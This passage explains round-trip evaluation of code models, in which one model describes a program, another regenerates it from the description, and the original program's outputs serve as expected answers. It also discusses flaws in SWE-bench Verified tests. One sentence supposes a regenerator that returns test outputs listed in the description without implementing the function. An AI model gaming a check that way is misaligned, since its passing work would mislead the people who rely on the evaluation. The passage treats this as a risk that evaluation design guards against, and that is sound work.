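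The original program's behavior is the independent element that a round trip needs. If the evaluator runs the original on every test input and uses its output as the expected answer, the expected answer in the test above changes from 2.5 to 2, and the new function fails. The model can still generate inputs, but the expected answers no longer come from it.

The model shouldn't choose all the inputs, though. If it only suggests lists of odd length, the two functions will agree on all of them. Fuzzing and the project's existing tests can add inputs that the model didn't suggest. The describer must not see those tests. Otherwise it could list their inputs and outputs in the description, and the regenerator could return the listed outputs without implementing the function.

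Human-written tests also have faults. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently and found serious problems with the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Tests can also be too lenient. According to research cited in *What's in a Benchmark?*, an average of 7.8% of the fixes from three systems that passed the benchmark's checks were wrong.

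Unmentioned function names are less of a problem in a round trip, because the describer sees the finished file and can include them, but lenient tests are just as harmful.

Comparison with the original program can show only whether the round trip preserved its behavior. Checking whether that behavior was what anyone wanted requires a human description or tests based on one. IdentityChain has both, so it can distinguish a model that repeats its own mistake from one that is right. In newer repositories, the same coding agent may have written both the program and its tests. Those tests can still detect a change in behavior, but they may be based on the agent's original misunderstanding, so someone has to check them against what the program's users asked for.
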